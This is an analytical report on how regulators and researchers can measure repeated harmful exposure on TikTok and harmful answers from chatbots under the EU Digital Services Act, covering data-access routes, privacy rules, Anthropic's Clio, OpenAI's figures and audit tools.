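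The officials said they had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They argued that hundreds of these videos in a row could damage a vulnerable person's mental health, even though one may be harmless. They said the case was the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system.

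TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, as Chan (2026) reported in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover, possibly in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

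The changes TikTok would have to make are also undecided. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make the controls easier to find and test the system regularly.

### What the Commission's evidence could show

The Commission has published little of its evidence. Officials told Martin and other journalists that they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and that specialists in mental health and system design had helped them examine some 20,000 videos. The officials kept their test methods secret so that platforms couldn't game the tests. They said they had not needed access to the exact algorithm.

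Twenty thousand videos is a small sample of what people watch. The median person who donated data to Zannettou and colleagues watched about 90 TikTok videos a day, so 20,000 videos are about a month of viewing by seven people at that rate. That may be enough to test how the feed responds to particular behaviour, but it can't show how many Europeans are in rabbit holes. The Commission may have learned more from TikTok's internal data, but it has not published an estimate.

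The Commission may not need to measure the size of the risk to prove that TikTok's risk assessment was inadequate, because a company can fail to investigate a risk of any size. To prove the second accusation, that TikTok's measures are ineffective, the Commission needs to know how much repetition remains when they are in use.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) set out a February 2026 finding against TikTok over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. After that finding, the law firm Slaughter and May asked what the Commission has to prove. This is similarly unclear in the November case, since "effective" could mean that a measure reduces repetition somewhat or reduces it to a safe level.

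Independent research supports parts of the Commission's account. In tests by Mosnar and colleagues, watching a video influenced the feed more than liking it or following its creator, though TikTok may not have received all the likes and follows. The *Washington Post*'s analysis of donated histories suggested that mental-health videos are harder to get out of a feed than videos about cats or politics.

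Other results are less favourable to the Commission's case. Kaplan and colleagues found that the "Not interested" button usually worked better than skipping. But they tested it only on videos about cooking, fitness and sports betting, so it might work less well for videos about sadness or dieting.

How strongly TikTok's algorithm reinforces a user's interests varies by subject. When Pecher and colleagues trained accounts on climate change alone, TikTok showed them almost no further videos about it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was therefore too sweeping when she said that whenever a user scrolls or likes a video, "the algorithm serves more of the same". TikTok would need to measure the effect separately for each subject that might be harmful.

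### Removals and repetition in TikTok's risk report

In its risk report for 2025, TikTok calls the problem "Concentrated Content". In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains that TikTok accepts in the report that its recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm wellbeing even when every video complies with its rules.

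TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which means avoiding a run of similar videos on sensitive themes. Isola points out that TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. The company rates the risks from online engagement "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. These ratings cover extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges as well as repeated content, so they don't show how much TikTok thinks dispersion helps.

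The figures TikTok cites for the lower rating concern a different problem. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) quotes them from the report. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy after users reported them. It removed another 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges.

Removing videos that break the rules does little to stop TikTok from repeatedly showing similar videos that are allowed. Suppose TikTok holds 10,000 videos about extreme dieting and removes the 500 that break its rules. A teenager who was being shown 40 dieting videos a day can still be shown 40 a day from the remaining 9,500. The number of removals therefore doesn't measure how well dispersion works.

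TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. That is less than 3% of its monthly users in the EU, who number well over 100 million. Chapman and Steinberg object that the figure can't show whether the filters work. To find out, TikTok would have to compare how often people saw a subject before and after they filtered it, and check whether similar videos without the chosen keyword replaced the filtered ones.

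The 2026 risk reports, which platforms began publishing late in the year, have similar gaps. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, conclude that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but it was unclear whether this covered all the synthetic videos on the service. The count also doesn't show how often people watched the labelled videos.

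### What TikTok could measure

If the Commission can make TikTok measure repetition in its own logs, it doesn't have to reconstruct millions of feeds. TikTok would first label videos on each sensitive subject, including permitted ones. It would then count how many each user received in a day or in any 50 consecutive videos, and report the share of users above several thresholds. Published prevalence figures leave out this share, called reach at *k*.

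TikTok may also be able to measure the effect of dispersion. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal TikTok review of the case of Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review found that he had been in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

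Withholding a safety measure from children is hard to defend, but the comparison itself is what an assessment of the measure needs. If TikTok assigned users to the group at random, it could calculate

Reduction = 1 − (share of users above the threshold with dispersion ÷ share above it without dispersion)

In an invented example, 2% of the control group and 1.5% of other users receive at least 20 videos about dieting in a day. Dispersion has then reduced heavy exposure by 25%, which TikTok might call effective. If ten million minors use the service with dispersion switched on, 150,000 of them would still receive at least 20 such videos in a day. A regulator would need both figures to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

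TikTok has measured its users' behaviour in detail before. Chapman and Steinberg reviewed documents from American lawsuits against the company, including a study showing that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 to 17 were active between midnight and 5 am. TikTok's leadership also initially required that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5%, a limit it could enforce only by measuring the tools' effect.

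These documents come mostly from the plaintiffs' side, many are undated, and few concern the recommender system. They make it hard to argue that TikTok couldn't calculate how often users see runs of similar videos, though they don't establish that it has already done so.

### Three routes to a platform's data

The DSA provides separate routes to data for regulators, for researchers who need public data and for researchers who need a platform's internal records.

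| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | What it could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' powers, including Article 40(1) and 40(3) | The Commission and the national regulator where the platform is based | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of how algorithms work | Exposure across the whole service |
| Public data, Article 40(12) | Qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits | Data that anyone can see on the service | Posts and their total views |
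| Non-public data, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Data needed to study systemic risks or the measures against them | Individual exposure, if the regulator approves the request |

The Commission can ask for documents, inspect a company's premises and order access to its databases and algorithms. It can also require a platform to explain how it designed and tested its recommender system. These powers give it access to the complete exposure table, but a regulator may use the data only to check compliance. Much of the data is confidential, so the public may learn the Commission's conclusion but be unable to repeat the analysis.

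Article 40(12) requires platforms to give researchers publicly accessible data without undue delay, and in real time where possible. Universities and non-profit organisations can use this route if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. It would help a project such as SIMODS, which got a random sample of posts only from LinkedIn, but public view counts still wouldn't show how many different people had seen the posts.

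Only Article 40(4) gives outside researchers a right to the individual rows of the table. The Commission set the detailed rules in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, which took effect on 29 October 2025. Its preamble gives examples of what researchers can request, including histories of what individual users were shown and how they reacted, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of tests of new features.

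Exposure and recommendation data are therefore covered in principle. The list gives examples of data researchers may request, but it does not guarantee access, because every request must also be necessary and proportionate. For instance, a study of repeated dieting videos could justify a sample of viewing sequences with rough age groups, but probably not everyone's full history with precise locations.

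### From application to access

A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, or to their own country's regulator, which makes an initial assessment and passes the application on. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán decides applications involving TikTok, Meta, Google and X. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, show that the data will be secure and promise to publish the results free of charge.

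The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request, which specifies the data and how the researcher will get access. For sensitive data, the researcher may have to work inside a secure computer system and take out only aggregate results. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has another 15 to rule on them. Together these steps can take about 20 weeks before the platform starts to prepare the data, so an outside team that wants to study an election during the campaign has to apply long beforehand.

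A platform can ask for changes to a request only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create serious security weaknesses or expose confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. According to the DSA's preamble, commercial interests should not lead to the refusal of data necessary for the research.

The trade-secret objection is stronger for some data than for others. The formula TikTok uses to rank videos is commercially valuable, and a very large set of viewing histories might help a competitor imitate it. But a competitor would gain little from knowing the share of teenagers shown at least 20 dieting videos in a day. Security is a more serious concern for data about how a platform detects manipulation, because spammers could use that data to avoid detection. The Commission made a similar argument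 for keeping its own test methods secret.

The objection that a platform doesn't have the data depends partly on what counts as data, which the DSA doesn't define. TikTok could have a log of every video it showed each user but never have calculated how many users received 20 similar videos in a row. It might then truthfully say that it doesn't have that figure. A researcher could instead request the log and calculate the figure, unless TikTok had deleted the log or never labelled the videos by subject.

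The delegated act requires platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, which should help researchers word their requests. But the platforms write these overviews themselves, so researchers could still miss useful data because they don't know to ask for it, as in the 2020 Facebook studies.

### Enforcement over researchers' access

The Commission's best-known actions over researchers' access concern public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting such data automatically, and its application process created further obstacles. The other two breaches concerned X's paid verification badges and its advertisement archive.

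In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. For example, the "random" option in TikTok's research interface returns only a small fraction of the available videos. A researcher who didn't know this might mistake a fault in the interface for a fall in the number of posts.

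The Commission has also used the DSA to improve access to advertisements. Large platforms must keep a public archive of the advertisements they show, including whom each one targeted and how many people it reached. The Commission found TikTok's archive inadequate in May 2025 and accepted the company's binding promises to fix it that December. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, these include showing each advertisement as it appears in users' feeds, providing any web addresses it links to, and updating the archive more quickly.

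Such an archive gives the reach of each advertisement, which public view counts don't. But it can't show how often one teenager saw advertisements for different diet products, because it doesn't link the viewers of one advertisement to those of another. It also misses ordinary videos in which a creator promotes a product without declaring it.

Public data is the easier test of the law because anyone can already see it by opening the app. If platforms resist giving researchers an efficient way to collect public posts, they are likely to resist requests for viewing histories even more.

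### Privacy and the ages of users

Platforms have a legitimate reason to be careful with viewing histories. A list of the eating disorder videos someone was shown may reveal something about their health, even if it omits their name. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health information special protection, which the DSA does not override.

On 17 September 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines have chapters on recommender systems, minors and risk assessment, but none on researchers' access to data under Article 40 of the DSA. Researchers and national regulators therefore still have to work out for themselves how much personal data a particular study justifies.

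The guidance affects what platforms can measure. The EDPB wants them to build data minimisation, using no more personal data than the purpose requires, into their response to systemic risks. It also considers that a platform that identifies such a risk will probably have to formally assess the effects on people's privacy. TikTok could still measure repetition by counting each user's exposures inside its own systems and publishing only the share of users above each threshold.

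Age is harder to handle. TikTok's risk report defines "Younger Users" as those with a declared age of 13 to 17, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 18 counts as an adult. If many children do this, the figures for minors will leave out some of the youngest. TikTok can estimate ages from behaviour, and one of its internal studies found that users predicted to be under 15 spent an average of 1.74 hours a day on the app.

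However, the EDPB advises platforms not to permanently store the ages or age ranges they estimate to meet their DSA duty to protect minors, if that duty is their only legal basis. A platform could still use the estimates to count exposures by age group and then delete them. But if it kept neither the estimates nor those counts, it couldn't later work out how many 13-year-olds had been in a harmful stream. Regulators would therefore need to choose the age groups before the measurement began.

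The EDPB's guidance also leaves open the possibility that choosing content for someone could count as an automated "decision" under the GDPR when the consequences are serious. The law restricts such decisions and in some cases lets people contest them. Someone who wanted to show that a stream of self-harm videos had serious consequences would need a record of what the service had shown them. This is another reason for platforms to keep accurate viewing histories and for users to request them.

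### Checking TikTok's account from outside

Even if TikTok starts to publish figures on repetition, outsiders will want a way to check them. Test accounts can do part of the checking. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports that TikTok showed the organisation's test accounts videos romanticising suicide within three to four hours of scrolling.

This result could expose a false claim about how the service works, though it can't confirm or refute an estimate of how many teenagers see such videos. If TikTok reported that its safeguards never allow more than two videos on a sensitive subject in any 50, one correctly recorded account that received ten in 50 would disprove that claim. Amnesty's accounts also received material more extreme than the permitted videos the Commission chose to study, which suggests that measuring only permitted content would miss part of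 the problem.

Donated histories could provide another check, because people in the EU have a right to their own data whether or not TikTok approves of the research. If TikTok reported that 1.5% of users received at least 20 dieting videos in a day, a random panel of 1,100 people should include about 16 or 17 of them. Finding 60 would cast serious doubt on the figure. If the panel were volunteers, the same gap might only mean that people with troubling feeds were keener to take part. The Commission could then use its own powers to find out whether that was the reason or TikTok's figure was wrong.

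## ChatGPT and answers that only one person sees

Because ChatGPT writes a new answer to every question, researchers have to group similar answers before they can measure prevalence or reach. The rates they report depend on how they choose the groups.

### How grouping changes the measured rate

Suppose 100 people receive 1,000 answers from a chatbot in a week, and a researcher wants to know how common harmful dieting advice is. The figures below are invented.

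| Answers counted | Number of answers | Prevalence | People who received one | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for eating dangerously little | 12 | 1.2% | 4 | 4% |
| Any advice on losing weight | 40 | 4% | 15 | 15% |
| Anything about food or fitness | 100 | 10% | 45 | 45% |

All three rows describe the same week. The first row leaves out an answer that praises skipping meals but contains no plan, and the last row includes soup recipes.

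The harmful share also depends on whether we count answers or conversations. If the 1,000 answers came from 200 conversations, and the 12 dangerous plans came from five of those conversations, the harmful share is 1.2% of answers but 2.5% of conversations.

Researchers also need the rest of the conversation to label an answer correctly. A plan for losing five kilos may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone who mentioned an eating disorder ten messages earlier.

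### How Clio groups conversations

The companies that run chatbots hold every conversation, so they can group far more answers than anyone else. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to do this without staff reading the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out private details.
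2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. Clio discards any group that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another check by a model removes groups whose descriptions still reveal something private.
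6. Clio combines the groups into broader ones, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen subjects and work down to thousands.

The broader groups can cover very different subjects. In a test on public chats, one person asked about metaphysics and another asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor. Clio put the two chats in different narrow groups but in the same top-level one, "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". The size of that group is therefore a poor measure of interest in either subject.

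Clio sorts conversations fairly accurately. Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial chats on known subjects, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category. For artificial chats on harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. Staff also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the mistakes were in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the subjects discussed.

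The main published results cover a random sample of one million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude. They exclude business customers and anyone who reaches Claude through other companies' software. They also group conversations by what users asked Claude to do, so they measure what people ask for better than what Claude tells them. For example, a count of people who asked about vaccines doesn't measure how many of them received a false reply.

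This kind of analysis is fairly cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

### Minimum group sizes and rare harms

If a group contains only one person's conversations, its description could identify that person, even without a name. Someone who knows that a mayor in a small town is getting divorced might recognise a description of the mayor's questions. Minimum group sizes reduce this risk. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions.

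This is evidence that the safeguards usually work, but unlike differential privacy, they provide no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's. An attacker could get around a minimum group size by opening many accounts and filling them with conversations resembling the target's. The target's group would then be large enough to publish, though most of its members would be fake.

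The same minimum can hide a serious harm. Suppose Clio required 50 accounts per group, and one conversation in 50,000 contained dangerous advice about self-harm. A sample of a million conversations would include about 20 such cases, too few to form a group. If the service handled 100 million conversations a week, about 2,000 of them would contain the advice.

Rare cases can also be hard to find within a larger group. Clio assigns every conversation to some group, so the 20 cases might end up among thousands of ordinary conversations about stress, under a harmless title. A larger sample would help only if the software put the cases in their own group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

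Outsiders see only the Clio results that pass Anthropic's privacy checks, but Anthropic can see more. When it uses Clio to investigate abuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The version of Clio described in 2024 didn't support analysis by location, so Anthropic couldn't have used it to give a regulator a rate for one country.

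A company can still publish how often a rare harm occurs by using software to label every conversation for a harm that someone has defined in advance, then releasing only the total. A total of 20 in a million identifies nobody. But this method can't find unexpected harms, which grouping is meant to discover.

### OpenAI's figures on use and distress

OpenAI has published figures on ChatGPT conversations. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify messages from more than a million conversations. They excluded users who said they were under 18 and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training. A regulator therefore can't use the results to answer questions about children, and the sample may leave out some of the people with the most sensitive conversations.

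OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking appeared in 0.05% of messages. The first figure is a weekly reach and the second a prevalence, and their definitions differ slightly. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so 0.15% would be just over a million people a week.

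OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Weekly figures don't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same people were in distress every week, 0.15% of a stable group of users would be affected over the year. If different people were in distress each week, 7.8% would be affected, which is 52 times as many. OpenAI could calculate the true number from its logs.

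The rates also measure only what users wrote. A million people a week may have told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, but the rates don't measure how many of them received a dangerous answer.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change rates this low considerably. Outsiders can't check how OpenAI's software labels conversations, but Anthropic's experience suggests what can go wrong. Anthropic's safety software flagged only 31% of conversations in a group that Clio had titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes". It also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and conversations about monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

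### Conversations donated by users

Users can give researchers their ChatGPT conversations in the same way as their TikTok histories. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people to study how people's use changes over time. The conversations ran from December 2022 to January 2026 and contained 825,000 turns, each a message and ChatGPT's reply.

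A ChatGPT file contains the full text of every saved conversation, so researchers can read exactly what the person was shown, whereas a TikTok viewing history only links to videos. Having the full text also makes donation more intrusive. Karnam and colleagues did not collect the file of profile details, but people often reveal personal information in their conversations. The team will delete the dataset within three years of finishing the project, and nobody will be able to re-examine it after that.

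OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the conversations. ChatGPT suggested how to continue the conversation in about 43% of turns, and participants followed the suggestion in 18.3% of all turns. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period, with a noticeable increase after the release of GPT-4o.

This is a striking change, but the last measure also depends on how long conversations are. If people followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns at random, a two-turn conversation would have a 33% chance of including at least one such turn, and a six-turn conversation would have a 70% chance. Longer conversations could therefore explain part of the increase.

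The participants were mostly heavy ChatGPT users. Karnam and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. About half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. Only four were 65 or older, and none was under 18.

WildChat is a public collection of chats from a website that offered a free chatbot to people who agreed to share their conversations. Only 837 of its 2.6 million users met the same activity standard. Karnam and colleagues compared their participants with 300 of these heavy users. The WildChat users' conversations averaged 2.6 turns, and the participants' averaged six. People may behave differently on a free website that publishes their chats than in a private account.

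### Conversations that users published

Some people share chatbot conversations through public links. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched for these links in the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, and collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. ChatGPT accounted for 72% of them and Claude for less than 1%.

These records include details that a plain transcript would omit, such as the sources an answer cited. Grok's answers cited posts on X 40,624 times and Wikipedia 12,507 times. Researchers could learn a lot from these citations about where chatbots get their information, especially since Grok and X belong to the same company.

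Shared chats are much less useful for estimating what most people see. People may share an answer because it is funny, impressive or shockingly wrong, and are unlikely to share a conversation about their debts. The dataset also includes only chats whose links the Internet Archive saved. For every service except Perplexity, the dataset doesn't identify which conversations came from the same person, so it can't be used to calculate reach.

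The measured rate of toxic messages in the dataset depends on the software that labels them. Detoxify classified 1.6% of the chatbots' messages as toxic, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2%. Detoxify flagged more of the users' messages than OpenAI's tool did, 4.1% compared with 2.9%. Yan and colleagues excluded languages that Detoxify doesn't support, which may account for some of the difference.

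The most common uses of chatbots also look different in each source.

| Source | Conversations | Most common uses |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million on Claude | Web and mobile app development, over 10%; writing, research and education, 6–10% each |
| Chatterji and colleagues | More than 1 million on ChatGPT | Practical guidance, information seeking and writing, together nearly 80% |
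| Karnam and colleagues | 138,000 donated from ChatGPT | Health, 10.1%; finance, 9.4% |
| Yan and colleagues | 142,808 published from five chatbots | Information seeking, 39.6%; technical help, 12.4%; writing, 10.1% |

Some of these differences are real, because they appear even when the method is the same. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on conversations with Claude, on WildChat and on another public collection, and found that the mix of uses varied a lot. WildChat contained many requests for text to feed into an image generator, while the other public collection had more attempts to test a chatbot's limits.

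The categories also differ. A question about knee pain counts as "health" in the donated conversations but could count as "practical guidance" or "information seeking" in OpenAI's study. The table therefore can't show whether donors asked about health more often than other ChatGPT users. Researchers would have to apply the same categories to both groups' conversations to find that out.

### Test prompts and the real mix of questions

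Anyone can send a chatbot a set of questions and check the answers. The investigator controls the wording, can repeat each question many times and doesn't need anyone's private conversations. This makes test prompts good for comparing two models, or for checking whether a company has fixed a known fault. They can't show how often real users receive a bad answer, because this also depends on what users ask:

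Bad answers in real use = sum, over all kinds of question, of (share of real questions × rate of bad answers to that kind)

A test measures how often a chatbot gives wrong answers to the questions in the test, but people may ask a different mix of questions. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 2% of simple questions about voting and 30% of complicated ones. A test with equal numbers of each would find that 16% of answers are wrong. If 95% of the questions people ask are simple, they get wrong answers 3.4% of the time. If only 70% are simple, the figure is 10.4%.

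OpenAI tested ChatGPT's replies with more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. In an October 2025 post, it reported that an updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. The improvement is good evidence that the update helped. But the remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the million people who discuss suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT each week receive an unsuitable reply, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases.

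A person may also reach a dangerous answer only after an hour of discussion, while investigators often test a single question in a new account. They can write longer test conversations, but they need real conversations to know which sequences of messages are common.

### Stored memories and generated video

ChatGPT can store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. Two people might ask whether to stop taking a medicine and get different advice because ChatGPT has stored the fact that one of them is pregnant. An investigator with an empty account would see neither answer.

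Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI tested how one stored fact, the user's name, affected a chatbot's replies in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). They took real requests, had the chatbot answer them for users with different names, and used another language model to compare the replies. When asked for a story, the chatbot tended to give the main character the gender suggested by the user's name. Users with women's names also received friendlier and simpler language slightly more often.

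This design combines the control of a test with a real mix of requests, which outsiders rarely have. Outsiders could try something similar with donated conversations, changing one memory at a time, much as the audit of X changed an account's age or location. However, the list of files that Karnam and colleagues received doesn't include stored memories, so their records show what ChatGPT told each person but may not contain everything that shaped the answer. A name is also a very small part of what a chatbot may remember, and several memories together could have effects that no single one has.

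Feeds of AI-generated video can be easier to measure than chatbots. Meta launched such a feed, Vibes, in September 2025. When users publish generated videos, each video can have many viewers, so researchers can use view counts and viewing histories as they do on TikTok. If a service generated each video for only one viewer, researchers would have to group the videos by meaning. They would also need copies of the videos, because links wouldn't work if the service didn't keep them.

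### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

ChatGPT now counts as a "very large online search engine" in EU law. The European Commission took this decision on 31 August 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and it means that OpenAI must meet the law's strictest duties, including independent audits. Sources give different dates for when these duties begin. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November, and PPC Land (2026) gives the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027".

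The designation is based on OpenAI's own count of 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, more than three times the 45 million threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now lists 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. Both figures count only people who used ChatGPT's online search features, not everyone who receives its answers. The Commission publishes companies' user counts without endorsing the methods behind them.

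It is unclear how far the new duties cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. For example, Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, drawing on reporting by Politico, that the law should cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. A user could easily move from one to the other, and an audit of only the candidate list would miss any misleading advice that followed.

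The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which both searches the web and responds to users in other ways. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the law also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems", and argue that ordinary chat could qualify as one. But they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. The argument for including chat seems stronger for ChatGPT than for Snapchat, because searching and chatting take place in the same conversation and the same model writes both kinds of answer. The Commission has not yet decided whether ordinary chat should be included.

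The DSA is difficult to apply to ChatGPT partly because, as Mast (2026) explains in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, the law was designed for companies that distribute other people's content, whereas a chatbot also creates its own. Even ordinary search engines fit awkwardly, because the law doesn't assign them to any of its three categories of intermediary (*Between Search and Platform*, 2026). Mast still considers the designation defensible, since many people use ChatGPT as a search engine and the law allows search results in any format. He also argues that assessments should examine how people in the EU use the service, as well as developers' laboratory tests.

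Designation gives researchers two possible routes to data. Their right to public data will have limited use, because most ChatGPT conversations are private and the published ones are unrepresentative. Article 40(4), which lets vetted researchers request internal data, is more promising. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using it to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. Progress may be slow, since researchers had withdrawn six of the eight applications that Germany's regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

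A researcher could ask OpenAI to apply a published definition of, for example, false voting advice to a random sample of European conversations, then report the share of answers and users affected. OpenAI would not have to hand over transcripts, and the sample would reflect the real mix of questions, histories and memories. If the duties turn out to cover only search, the request could cover only answers for which ChatGPT used search.

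## Designs for permanent measurement of what people see

Most of the studies described so far covered a few weeks or months of one service. Their results can go out of date whenever a platform changes its recommender system, and the studies are slow to repeat. Researchers in Slovakia, a British taskforce and an international group of experts have each proposed ways to measure feeds more regularly.

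### A statistical model of users

The Kempelen Institute (KInIT) in Slovakia began its AI-Auditology project in August 2024 to make audits with test accounts more realistic and easier to repeat. KInIT's *Social media model and user interaction prediction methods* (2026) describes the project's central idea, a statistical model of each platform's users. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether YouTube's search engine shows more anti-vaccine claims to some age groups than others. The investigator would use the model to help decide what ages to give the test accounts, what they should search for, and how many videos they should watch, skip or like. Software would then run the accounts, record what they received and label it.

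The model is still simple. A file for each platform lists the percentage of users in each age group, gender and region, along with some averages. The software draws an age, gender and region for each simulated user. It then looks up the user's favourite subjects and daily viewing time by region, and how often they interact with videos by age.

TikTok twice rejected the team's applications for access to its data. After two appeals, it accepted that the team was eligible but offered only a restricted system without enough data for the project. The team also examined opinion polls, research papers and platforms' own reports, but found the most information in marketing blogs.

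Some of the resulting figures look plausible. In the example file for TikTok, users watch each video for an average of 21 seconds, close to the roughly 18 seconds in the histories collected by Zannettou and colleagues. But the file sets the interaction rate at 15% of videos for every user aged 18 to 24, although donated histories show that some people like far more videos than others. Accounts that all behave like the average user would miss this variation, including the unusual habits that may lead to the most harmful feeds.

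KInIT has also built a simulated user that uses a language model to choose a reaction to each video. It has no memory, so it reacts to a twentieth cooking video in a row as if it were the first. The team plans to add memory and calls the current version a proof of concept.

### What the Slovak project has tested

KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) describes software that runs accounts on TikTok and YouTube Shorts. The software opens each account in its own browser, connects through a chosen country and saves a screenshot every second. A researcher still has to help create the accounts, because platforms may ask for a phone number or set a puzzle to keep out bots.

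The two audits that the team describes in detail, including the test of contentious topics by Pecher and colleagues, used fixed rules instead of the simulated user. In both, an account watched, liked and bookmarked any video that matched its assigned interest and skipped the rest. These rules don't reproduce ordinary viewing, and TikTok may have failed to register some of the likes, as in the tests by Mosnar and colleagues.

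The other audit concerned advertising to minors, which the DSA forbids platforms to target by profiling. Eight accounts took part, one minor and one adult for each of four interests: beauty, fitness, gaming and politics. The team calculated

Profiling effect = share of an account's advertisements that match its interest − share on that subject among advertisements shown to accounts of the same age with other interests

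If 40% of a fitness account's advertisements are about fitness, compared with 10% for other accounts of the same age, the effect is 30 percentage points. The team found that TikTok appeared to obey the ban for advertisements it sold itself. But creators' promotional videos shown to minors closely matched the minors' interests, especially when the creators had not declared the videos as advertising. This targeting was stronger than that of formal advertisements shown to adults.

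A regulator that monitored only formal advertisements would have missed these videos. But the evidence is limited because the study had only one account for each age and interest. The team also had to drop politics from the analysis because both political accounts had received many AI-generated satires and videos about Pakistani politics, which were hard for both software and people to label.

For the other subjects, two researchers checked 113 videos and agreed with the software about the type of advertisement in 90% and 89% of cases. A permanent system would have to replace its labelling software as better models appeared. Since KInIT keeps screenshots, investigators could relabel an old sample with the new software and measure the difference.

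The project's planned 23 months ended in June 2026. KInIT calls its methods first prototypes. They make tests easier to repeat, but nobody has yet used them to represent a platform's population.

### Britain's proposed data intermediary

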